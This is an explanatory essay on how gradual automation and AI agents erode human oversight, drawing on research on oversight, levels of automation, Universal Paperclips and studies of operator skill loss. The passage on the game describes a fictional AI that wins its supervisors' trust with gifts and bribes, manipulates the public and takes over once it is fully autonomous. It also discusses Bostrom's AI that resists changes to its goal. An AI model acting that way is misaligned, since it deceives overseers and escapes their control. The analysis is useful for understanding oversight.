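# The gradual handover of production from people to AI, and what it does to oversight

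## What does it mean to hand production over by degrees?

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council book on air traffic control, defines automation to include any device that takes over, wholly or partly, a function people once performed. People seldom hand over a whole line of work at once. In a gradual handover, they pass work and decisions to machines in steps, each small enough to accept on its own, and get used to one step before taking the next. Factories and cockpits have gone through such handovers. Offices are now going through one with AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages.

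A metalworker who makes shelf brackets starts by cutting the sheet, drilling it, bending it and filing off the burr herself. This is manual production, and if the drill is blunt, she feels it in the first hole. Later she buys a press that stamps out a bracket in one stroke. This is automation, and her job is now to set the press, feed it and measure a bracket every so often. Years later she has twenty presses, software that schedules them and orders the steel, and a screen that shows output, scrap and late orders. She may go weeks without touching a bracket. This is systems management, in which a person looks after machines that largely run one another. Players of the browser game *Universal Paperclips* go through the same three stages.

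A worker making brackets at a bench can correct each one as she makes it. At a press she corrects a batch, and in the plant she corrects a setting that governs thousands of brackets. She no longer handles the metal, but she can now notice faults that are invisible from any single bench, such as one that adds one per cent to the scrap of twenty presses.

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine runs the process and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT studied this arrangement for remotely operated undersea vehicles. An operator on a ship who wants to remove a nut from a bolt on the sea floor can steer the remote arm through every turn, or she can store the routine (grip, turn, pull, check whether the nut still resists, repeat), press a button and watch, ready to stop the arm.

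People tend to stop noticing the steps they have completely handed over. The National Research Council observed that once a machine fully performs a function, people stop calling it automation and see only a machine at work. Its examples are the electric starter motor, which replaced the hand crank on cars, and the automatic lift. People who try to add up how much they have handed over will probably leave out the oldest items.

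### What oversight requires

Oversight is people's ability and will to notice what a system does, understand it, stop or correct it, and undo the result, which a job title or a signature does not guarantee. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions that a person must meet to do that. It treats them as jointly necessary and sufficient.

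The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide this power, and neither does an override that is available for only a split second. Sterz and colleagues distinguish these pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. For example, halting a production line for fun is a real option if the stop button works, even though it would be foolish.

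The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. She needs self-control, meaning the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may lose it through boredom because so little happens. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must also guard against unfair selection has a conflict when the only remedy is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

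A person can keep the full right to decide and still oversee an AI poorly. For example, a university admissions officer might sign off every ranking that an AI tool produces. She can overturn any of them, so she keeps her causal power. But she sees only a name and a score, has forty seconds for each file, and cannot tell what the tool weighed. She therefore lacks epistemic access, and her signature adds almost no oversight. If she must also write a report when she overrules the tool, but not when she agrees, she may lose the intention to oversee it properly. Sterz and colleagues expect that some overseers in that position will let a doubtful output stand because they fear they could not justify overriding it.

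Philosophers commonly require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so the four together amount to responsibility plus the right intentions. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. These self-reports do not show how well anyone oversaw the drone, but someone who feels neither informed nor involved is unlikely to monitor it closely.

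Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument, which measurement alone could not settle. They treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given job requires. This is a problem for a gradual handover, because after a small loss on any of the four conditions, the oversight that remains can always pass as effective enough.

### Ten levels, and four functions

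The best-known way to describe how far a handover has gone is the scale of levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone. The table paraphrases Sheridan's 1987 wording, and its right-hand column shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
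|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing from the short list and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | A veto with a deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
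| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if the computer selects the matter for reporting | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The levels are not evenly spaced. Up to level 5, nothing happens until the operator acts. At level 6, silence counts as consent, so the result is the same whether the operator is satisfied or distracted. At level 7, as the National Research Council points out, the operator learns of the decision but cannot influence it. She can then affect the outcome only if she can undo the action afterwards. From level 8 upwards, she also knows less, because she has to know that there is something to ask about.

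A high level is not a fault in itself. The National Research Council suggests that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or above and a baby-sitting robot no higher than level 2. It also separates autonomy, which is how much a system does after the operator has started it, from authority, which is the power to do things the operator cannot override. Its example is the software that keeps an airliner within safe flight limits. Pilots of the Airbus A320 could exceed those limits only by switching off some of the flight control computers, while crews of the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 could override them directly.

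A single number also doesn't show which part of a job people have handed over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions and rates each separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it.

Inspecting finished brackets shows why the split is useful. Suppose cameras photograph every bracket on the line, and software measures the images and estimates which brackets are likely to crack. A light comes on above each suspect bracket, and a worker decides whether to lift it off the belt. Gathering and analysis are almost fully automatic. The choice is near level 4, because the software recommends and the worker decides, and the action is entirely manual. The plant could instead have a worker examine each bracket by eye and mark the bad ones for a robot arm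 to remove. Calling both lines half automated would obscure which stages are automated in each.

The worker who examines brackets by eye can tell when the arm removes the wrong one. The worker who follows the light performs the last physical step, which looks like control, but she can't independently check whether the light is right unless she has a gauge and the time to use it. Automating analysis can therefore take away a person's ability to judge the work even while she still does it by hand.

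### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter vocabulary that comes partly from arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguished three cases. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), "in the loop" now generally means some direct involvement in a process, and "on the loop" means oversight of a process that otherwise runs automatically. On the ten-level scale, a human in the loop corresponds roughly to level 5 and below, and a human on the loop to level 6.

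These phrases describe a person's position but not what she can do from it. Human Rights Watch, which opposed fully autonomous weapons, put a weapon in that category even with a human on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter. It quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamps an attack provides no effective oversight.

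*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three older uses of "human in the loop" that have merged. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in weapons the human authorises force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that developers use for training. The user of an AI agent now does all three, often while trying to finish her own work. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, this is a role conflict, because the person who is supposed to slow the agent down also wants the result quickly.

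### Guidance and enabling work

A person can work with a system all day without steering it. Guidance is human input that decides what a system makes and how, such as setting goals, choosing between approaches and correcting errors. Enabling work is human input that lets the system produce more but doesn't steer it, such as granting access, supplying resources and clearing queues. The bracket maker gives guidance when she decides that the next bracket should carry twice the load, and does enabling work when she pays the steel bill or frees a jammed belt.

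*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an agent, with the line between guidance and enabling work falling near the middle. It illustrates all five with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and asks the agent for help. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any moment. As a consultant, she leaves both to the agent, which asks for her preferences and direction. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, needs a password or needs her approval for something consequential. As an observer, she can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

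Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent stops to ask a question in both cases. It may ask a consultant what she wants from the finished report, whereas it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. The approver can still steer a little, because the agent offers alternatives if she refuses. She doesn't steer at all when she types in a database password. As a rough test, a person was doing enabling work if the report would have come out the same with another competent person in her place.

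The distinction also matters for risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click first. A safety test that measures only whether an agent succeeds alone would rank the second as safer, but they argue that the risks are about the same if the click is a formality.

They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that consults its user before every action, or a simple one that runs unattended. If they are right, a person or company chooses each move from consultant to approver, and no advance in AI forces it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a practical method for classifying AI agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses these roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

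### How reasonable steps might add up

Suppose the bracket maker makes five changes over ten years. She lets the software reorder steel without asking her, since it has never ordered wrongly. She cuts hand measurement from one bracket in fifty to one in five hundred, because nobody has found a bad one in months. Then she installs the cameras and sells the gauges. The last employee who could set a press by hand retires, and she does not replace him. Finally, she promises her customers overnight delivery, so she would now lose a contract if the line stopped. Each change has a good reason, and a sensible owner might well make all five.

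Then the steel supplier changes the alloy, and the brackets start to crack under load in a way the cameras cannot detect. She still has the right to stop the plant, and the stop button works. But nobody in the building knows of a reason to press it, and if somebody did press it, nobody could make the brackets any other way.

The general claim examined here is that a series of individually reasonable steps can leave nobody able to correct the system, even without malice or malfunction. Mitchell and colleagues defend a strong version for AI agents, in which giving an agent more autonomy leaves its user less able to oversee it. Their position paper relies on other people's studies. Part of the argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who held in 1983 that automation erodes the skills its operators need in an emergency.

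Suppose another owner makes the same five changes but spends some of the savings on a test rig and an engineer who loads brackets until they break. The engineer catches the new alloy within a week. Oversight in her plant has changed form, and may even be better than it was at the bench. But none of the five changes required her to buy the rig, and until the alloy changed, the rig appeared in her accounts only as a cost.

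## How does the game Universal Paperclips show the handover?

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game that Frank Lantz, director of the New York University Game Center, released on 9 October 2017. It is a clicker game, in which the player presses a button to raise a number and then spends that number on things that raise it faster. Here the number is a count of paperclips, and the player plays an AI whose only task is to make as many as possible. Two million people played it, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a history of the game.

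Lantz took the theme from a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom was arguing that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal was to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

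Bostrom's paper doesn't describe a gradual handover. He thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, and he warned against seeing superintelligence as one more tool that adds incrementally to human abilities. The game's small steps come from its genre. A clicker game has to start with almost nothing and let the player earn each new power, so Lantz's AI begins with one button and no money.

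Two handovers then happen at the same time. The player hands her own chores to machines, as the bracket maker did, and human supervisors who never appear give her resources and freedom. She plays as the AI, so she sees their decisions only as a number that goes up.

### From the button to the business

At the start, the player makes each paperclip by pressing a button marked "Make Paperclip", which uses an inch of wire. She sells the clips for $0.25 each and can change the price at any time. Clips sell faster at a lower price.

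Twenty sales at that price bring in $5, enough for the first AutoClipper, a machine that makes clips without any clicking. She then hardly needs to make clips herself. Instead, she decides how many machines to own and whether she has enough wire to feed them. She also starts cutting the price when unsold clips pile up. Once faster machines flood the market with clips, she may have to charge $0.04 or less, according to the player-written Universal Paperclips Wiki. She still sets the price herself, because none of the first-phase upgrades listed on the wiki does it for her.

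At 2,000 clips the AI gains its own computer, with one processor and one unit of memory. Processors produce operations, which the player uses for research projects, and each unit of memory stores up to 1,000 operations. One project uses 750 operations to make her AutoClippers 25 per cent faster, and another uses 1,750 to get 50 per cent more wire from every spool. Adding a processor or a unit of memory takes one point of trust, which the supervisors grant. The player starts to manage the AI's growth as well as the factory, because she has to divide that trust between processors, which produce operations faster, and memory, which allows projects that need more operations.

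After the player has bought wire fifteen times, the game offers WireBuyer, which takes 7,000 operations to unlock and buys a new spool whenever she runs out. The wiki advises waiting, because buying by hand still works and the operations are more useful elsewhere. That changes once she has MegaClippers, machines 500 times as powerful as a standard AutoClipper. By then three upgrades have typically lengthened the original 1,000-inch spool to 1,000 × 1.5 × 1.75 × 2 = 5,250 inches. At 1,500 clips a second, the wiki's rough figure for MegaClippers, that spool lasts three and a half seconds. The player could still refuse WireBuyer, but her decision to speed up production has made buying by hand impractical. Once she uses WireBuyer, she stops looking for cheap wire and instead checks that her revenue covers what it spends.

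The player hands over investing in a similar way. Algorithmic Trading, which requires 10,000 operations and becomes available at 8 trust, opens a fund that picks stocks by itself. The player deposits money and chooses a level of risk. With a few upgrades the fund earns so much that, according to the wiki, "the business part is basically over", and the player no longer depends on selling clips to pay for making them. Weinberger reported in *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson* that after about three hours he had made over 700 million paperclips, "and yet, really, I've done nothing at all".

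### What the supervisors reward

The AI earns trust partly by making clips. After the two points at 2,000 clips, the supervisors grant another at 3,000, 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on, with each milestone the sum of the previous two. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the total reaches 20 points at about 11 million clips and 30 at 1.3 billion. Reaching 100 through milestones alone would take about 6 × 10²³ clips, so the AI has to find other sources of trust.

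Most of the rest comes from gifts and displays of ability. The AI spends operations and two other currencies, creativity and yomi, on these. Its processors generate creativity when its memory is full, and it earns yomi by running simulated strategy tournaments.

| What the AI provides or does | What it spends | Trust it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Six small feats, from a limerick to a geometry problem | 10 to 250 creativity each | 1 each |
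| "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a study of human values | 500 creativity, 20,000 operations, 3,000 yomi | 1 |
| A cure for male pattern baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| A cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World peace | 30,000 operations, 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| A solution to global warming | 50,000 operations, 4,500 yomi | 15 |
| A takeover of its biggest rival, then a full monopoly | $1 million, then $10 million and 3,000 yomi | 1 each |
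| Cash gifts to the supervisors | $500,000, then $1 million, doubling each time | 1 each |

In the game, curing baldness earns the AI twice as much trust as curing cancer. This is presumably a joke, but it fits supervisors who reward whatever pleases them. As Vice observed in its review, such gifts matter to the AI only because they earn trust.

None of this tells the supervisors what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose they had built a different AI, one that cared about people and made paperclips only because they had asked it to. It too would pass 3,000 clips and then 5,000, and it would gladly cure cancer. The supervisors would see much the same record from either machine. In the terms of probability theory, the odds that they should give to a harmful goal after seeing the record are:

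odds after = odds before × P(record if the goal is harmful) ÷ P(record if the goal is harmless)

If both machines would produce the record equally reliably, the fraction equals one and the odds stay the same. The supervisors have learned that the AI is competent, and competence would make a harmful goal more dangerous. Yet they give the AI more computing power after each success, as if a clean record were evidence about its goal.

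The AI can also lose trust. If it runs out of wire and has no way to raise money, it can beg the supervisors for one more spool, which lowers its trust by one point. Hypno Harmonics, a project that uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence customers, requires 7,500 operations and also lowers trust by one point. The AI therefore loses as much trust for going broke as for starting to manipulate the public. In both cases it keeps the processors and memory it already has.

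The AI in the game learns what people value through a project that also makes the four great gifts available. It uses the knowledge to please its supervisors and goes on wanting paperclips. This answers a common doubt about the story. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, Rhizome's sceptical review, questions whether such an intricate AI would remain unable to interpret what its creators meant. An AI might understand them and still keep its goal because, as Bostrom argues, a mind with one clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of adopting a different one, and so has no reason to switch.

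### When permission stops mattering

Once the AI has 85 trust and has made 101 million clips, it can gain more trust by giving the supervisors money. Nine such gifts cost $255.5 million in total, which a well-upgraded investment fund can supply. The AI can therefore gain the last points before 100 without doing anything more for humanity.

The player then spends 70,000 operations on designing HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors", and 100 trust on releasing them. The message "Full autonomy obtained" appears, and all of Earth's resources become available for making clips. It is unclear what happens to the people. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) points out that the AI's screen displays only information useful for its goal, and that people are no longer useful for that goal.

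Once the program's humanFlag variable is set to zero, trust has no further use, and the AI uses gifts from its own swarm of drones to add processors. The supervisors' consent mattered to the AI only while they controlled its supply of computing power. Bostrom had suggested that a confined superintelligence might escape by persuading its handlers to release it. Lantz's AI persuades its supervisors gradually. At each milestone, they decide not whether to give it the planet but whether to allow a small increase, such as ten more units of memory after it cures cancer.

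### Faster production, and less to decide

Efficiency drives both handovers. Each machine the player buys soon makes up for its price in extra clips, and the supervisors get sales or cures in return for each grant of trust. One step can also make the next hard to avoid, as when MegaClippers make it hard to do without WireBuyer.

Late in the game, Lantz puts the player in the supervisors' position. She sends self-copying probes into space and has to grant them trust, which lets them travel faster, copy themselves more often or survive more hazards. Each increase brings a warning that the risk of "value drift" has risen, meaning that more probes will abandon paperclips and turn on her. The wiki advises granting no more trust than necessary, but adds that the swarm needs at least 8 points to take off. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces one state of play in which 5.9 octillion of the probes' 77.6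 octillion descendants, or about one in thirteen, have been lost to drift. Unlike her former supervisors, the player can see on the screen how many probes she is losing, but she still grants them trust because she cannot grow without it.

Human input also shifts from directing the work to enabling it. Somebody presumably told the AI to make paperclips before the game begins, but the supervisors never guide it after that. They only approve more computing power and, if it begs, pay for a spool of wire. The player's role changes in the same way, though she keeps more choices. At first she decides how to make and sell each clip, and later she mostly removes whatever is limiting output. The wiki has a walkthrough that lists the purchases in order, with the number of processors and units of memory to hold at each point. Someone who follows it line by line still has to click and wait, but makes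 hardly any decisions.

Schmalzer argues that players go along with this because the game teaches them to think like the computer. They pursue its goal by its rules and see only the figures that bear on that goal. Customers, for instance, appear as a percentage labelled "Public Demand". He compares the effect to what slot machine gamblers call the machine zone, a trance in which they feel as if the machine were playing by itself. But he adds that players never have the computer's point of view, because they always deal with it through buttons and words designed for human users. Still, a player and a plant manager both watch a screen of output figures, and neither will notice a harm that no figure measures.

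### How far a game can serve as evidence

Lantz explained in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that he loved the genre, had been following the debate about AI safety, and wanted players to feel what it is like to pursue an arbitrary goal ruthlessly. He did not intend the game as a study of oversight or as a forecast. In Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips*, he called himself an optimist and said Bostrom's point was that a disaster is possible, which does not make it likely. The game shows that people could give up control through a series of attractive steps. But it is a story, and Lantz wrote both the AI and the humans who trust it, so it cannot show how often people would do this.

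The ending also depends on the AI's goal, which is harmful from the first click and never changes. An AI with the same powers that wanted only to supply as many paperclips as people need could reach 100 trust without any catastrophe. In the game, the handover removes people's chance to correct a bad goal but does not create that goal. Bostrom put most weight on the initial goal. He thought that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately give it up, so anyone who expects developers to get the goal right has less reason to fear the handover.

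A larger weakness is that the supervisors never inspect anything. In the first phase, they can't question the AI about its plans, test the drones in one town, or take back a processor. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, they have causal power at first, because they can withhold computing power and money, but almost no epistemic access. Part of this may be due to the point of view, since an AI that tracks only paperclips would not display its supervisors' private worries. But if an investigation changed anything, the supervisors would refuse a request or withdraw some trust, and they never do either. The AI loses trust only through projects it chooses itself, such as begging for wire. In a real company, customers would probably report an AI that had started to hypnotise them. The game therefore shows little about how working oversight decays, because its supervisors have so little oversight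 from the start. It also leaves out skill loss, since the "Make Paperclip" button is still there at the end and pressing it takes no practice.

Universal Paperclips is an incremental game, which Schmalzer, quoting the game designer Alexander King, defines as a game in which a number rises with little or no effort and the player spends it to make it rise faster. Players have to automate to see much of such a game, so the fact that they do is weak evidence about what people do at work, where they can often decline. But some of the players' automation goes beyond what Lantz built in. The wiki's advanced strategy is to buy no AutoClippers until well into the first phase and to run an autoclicker, a separate program that presses the button 50 to 80 times a second. The wiki recommends this partly because it is easier on the wrist.

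## What does supervising automation do to people?

*Universal Paperclips* leaves out how watching a machine for years affects a person. Researchers have studied these effects since the 1950s, first in factories and later in control rooms, cockpits and clinics.

### Skill on the factory floor

In 1954 James Bright of the Harvard Business School began to study what automation meant for the people who ran factories. He examined thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the day, including a Ford engine plant, a bread bakery, an oil refinery and a small coal mine, and published the results in 1958 as *Automation and Management*. Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) quotes the study at length.

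Bright graded each operation on seventeen levels of mechanisation, from the bare hand to machines that adjust their own action. He then charted what each level requires of the operator, including knowledge, experience and decision-making.

| Bright's levels | What controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The worker, by hand or with a tool she guides | Rises |
| 5 to 8 | A mechanism that still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, but the total falls |
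| 9 to 11 | External control, with a machine that at least signals its own needs | Most skills fall |
| 12 to 17 | A machine that modifies its own action | Nearly all skills fall steeply, many to nil |

Bright used a metalworker to illustrate the curve, which he called a hump. With a file, she needs dexterity. With a power tool that she guides by hand, she needs new kinds of dexterity and closer attention, and she has to know how to adjust the machine. Once a mechanism guides the tool, she can be replaced by a less skilled operator who mostly starts the machine, feeds it and inspects its output. At the top levels, the machine inspects its own work and corrects itself. Bright described the person who remains beside it as "a sort of watchman". By this account, the bracket maker needed the most skill when she used a power drill, and already needed less when she worked at her press.

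Bright wrote that he was "startled" at how seldom automation had upgraded factory work, as many people at the time assumed it would. He also examined the usual reply, that complicated machines need skilled people to maintain them. In one plant with 700 maintenance workers, 80 were electricians, and the plant engineer needed only three or four electronics repairers on each shift. Some plants did enlarge their maintenance staff substantially, but in the most automatic small refinery in the United States, maintenance workers made up 21 per cent of the workforce, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in conventional refineries.

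Bright measured what jobs required rather than what workers could do. A machinist who becomes a watchman still knows how to machine a part, at least for a while. Bright's hump also summarizes a "suggested average experience" across very different plants, which he studied from management's point of view. Braverman, a Marxist critic of management, accepted the findings but blamed the owners. He believed that machinery could let a small group of well-trained workers master a whole factory, but that employers chose to separate control from the work.

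Later researchers disagreed about the general trend. *Studying the Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs* (Lewis, 1996) reviews scholars who found that technology strips jobs of skill, others who found that it makes jobs more complex, and others who found winners and losers in the same workplace. *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner, had partly explained the disagreement by noting that studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in skill, while studies of single industries showed large swings in both directions. An economy can therefore gain as many skilled jobs as it loses, but if those jobs have moved to the firm that designs the machines, they are little help to a plant whose owner relies on the watchman to notice a fault.

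### From the pulp to the screen

A worker who moves away from the machine may also need a new kind of skill. Shoshana Zuboff, then at the Harvard Business School, studied such moves for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). According to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, she interviewed workers and managers at three paper mills, a drug maker, and firms in banking, insurance and telecommunications.

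Operators in the pulp mills had learned over years to judge the pulp by feel and smell. When the mills computerised, the operators moved to screens and had to work out the state of the pulp from columns of data. Zuboff called the skills they now needed "intellective". *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones's close reading of Zuboff's book, lists the three parts she identified: abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. The operator has to picture what is happening in the vat from a number on the screen, reason out why the number has changed, and go through the steps that will bring it back.

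The mill workers found this hard at first. They told Zuboff that they could no longer see or touch their work, and one compared it to driving down a highway with the lights out while someone else worked the accelerator. Many mistrusted the data. Others came to trust it completely, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that some of them could not recognise a real problem on the mill floor unless it showed up on their screens. Such an operator has lost the one check that does not depend on the computer, much like the bracket worker who follows the light above the belt.

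But Zuboff was hopeful about the screens. A computer that controls a process also records it, and she coined the verb "informate" for this second function. Workers who could read the record sometimes understood the plant better than they had when they worked at the machines, and some began to solve problems together that they had once kept to themselves. She thought the outcome depended largely on managers, who could teach operators to use the data or keep it for themselves. In one case that Burton-Jones quotes, the results were disappointing because the operators did not explore the data or experiment with it.

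Zuboff's interviews show how the change felt to operators and what could go wrong, but nobody counted how many faults the operators missed before and after the screens arrived. Burton-Jones also notes that Zuboff's theory doesn't predict the outcome, since workers' initial apprehension may grow or fade as they use the system.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a person in the control room may fail even if she is conscientious and once did the job well. The paper is about process industries such as chemical and power plants, where operators take over from the automatic controls when something abnormal happens.

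Her argument begins with designers, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. Operators usually have to watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators fill in a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

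Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what she sees. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than she can and uses more information, so she cannot check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, she is poorly placed to judge the results too. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

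When an operator has to take over from the automation, she is out of practice. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that this sense of timing deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Worse, when the output swings, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

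Her knowledge of the plant suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. In a handover that takes decades, the first group of supervisors may therefore make the arrangement look safer than it is.

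The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

In an abnormal situation, the operator has to take unusual actions, so she needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation has tended to make her neither. Better automatic systems give her less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

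Some operators seem to have understood the problem. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She thought that skill assured workers they could take over, and that without it the job was very boring yet carried great responsibility. Unterberger's *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques* (1963) quotes Bright's warning that a formal evaluation will often rate the automated job as worth less than the one it replaced. A company may then pay its overseers less just when it depends on them for the rarest and hardest decisions.

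*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and contains no new experiment. Its argument depends on the process being hard to stop. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended letting the machine shut itself down, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. That isn't possible with an aircraft in flight. The bracket maker had this option but lost it when she promised her customers overnight delivery.

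### Watching a machine that is usually right

Psychologists later tested parts of this argument. Automation complacency is the decline in checking that sets in when a machine is usually right. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. In a simplified flight simulation, participants steered to keep a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most malfunctions. The participants also had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

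One group supervised automation that was equally reliable throughout, while the other group's automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, and people with the variable system caught about four-fifths. The constant system's steady performance had led the first group to think they didn't need to watch the gauges.

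When the researchers then made monitoring the only task, participants detected faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation was constant or variable. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim that people cannot monitor for rare faults, at least in sessions this short. It suggests that the participants had sensibly moved their attention to other work that seemed to need it more. The result is also more relevant to offices than a study of pure boredom would be, because the user of an AI agent nearly always has something else to do.

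The experiment shows that constancy caused the difference, since the groups otherwise did the same work. But even the better version of its automation failed far more often than a real autopilot does. Participants who met several failures in an hour still became complacent, and a laboratory session cannot measure how much further attention falls when failures come once a year. The participants' lives were also not at risk. Professional pilots do somewhat worse in simulators than the public imagines. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, cites classic studies in which pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when the automation was wrong and they had the information to detect it in front of them.

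Once people notice that an automated system has failed, they have to do the job themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice by applying stored rules. Some worked by hand, some received advice, and others left progressively more to the system, up to full automation. Then the system broke down and everyone had to decide alone.

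People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after it broke down than people who had been working by hand. Endsley and Kiris also tested situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her. Participants under full automation could still report the basic facts but understood less well what the facts meant. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. An overseer may therefore be badly placed to take over even on her first day, before her skills have had time to fade.

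Experiments like these use small groups and artificial tasks, so it helps to check the pattern across many of them. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled eighteen experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were worse with the more automated systems.

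The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. The owner of the bracket plant takes that step when she stops showing workers an estimate of how likely each bracket is to crack and instead lights a lamp above the ones to remove. Workers then only have to follow the lamp, instead of using the estimate to form their own view.

The eighteen experiments varied widely in their tasks and measures, and Onnasch and colleagues combined them by statistical significance, so their result shows the direction of the trade-off but does not reliably show its size. It also doesn't measure how often failures happen, which a manager would need to know before deciding whether the gains in routine performance are worth it.

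### What people forget, and what they never learn

Skill loss, the weakening of a person's ability to do a task that a machine now does, takes longer to develop than a laboratory session lasts. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues looked for it among airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use.

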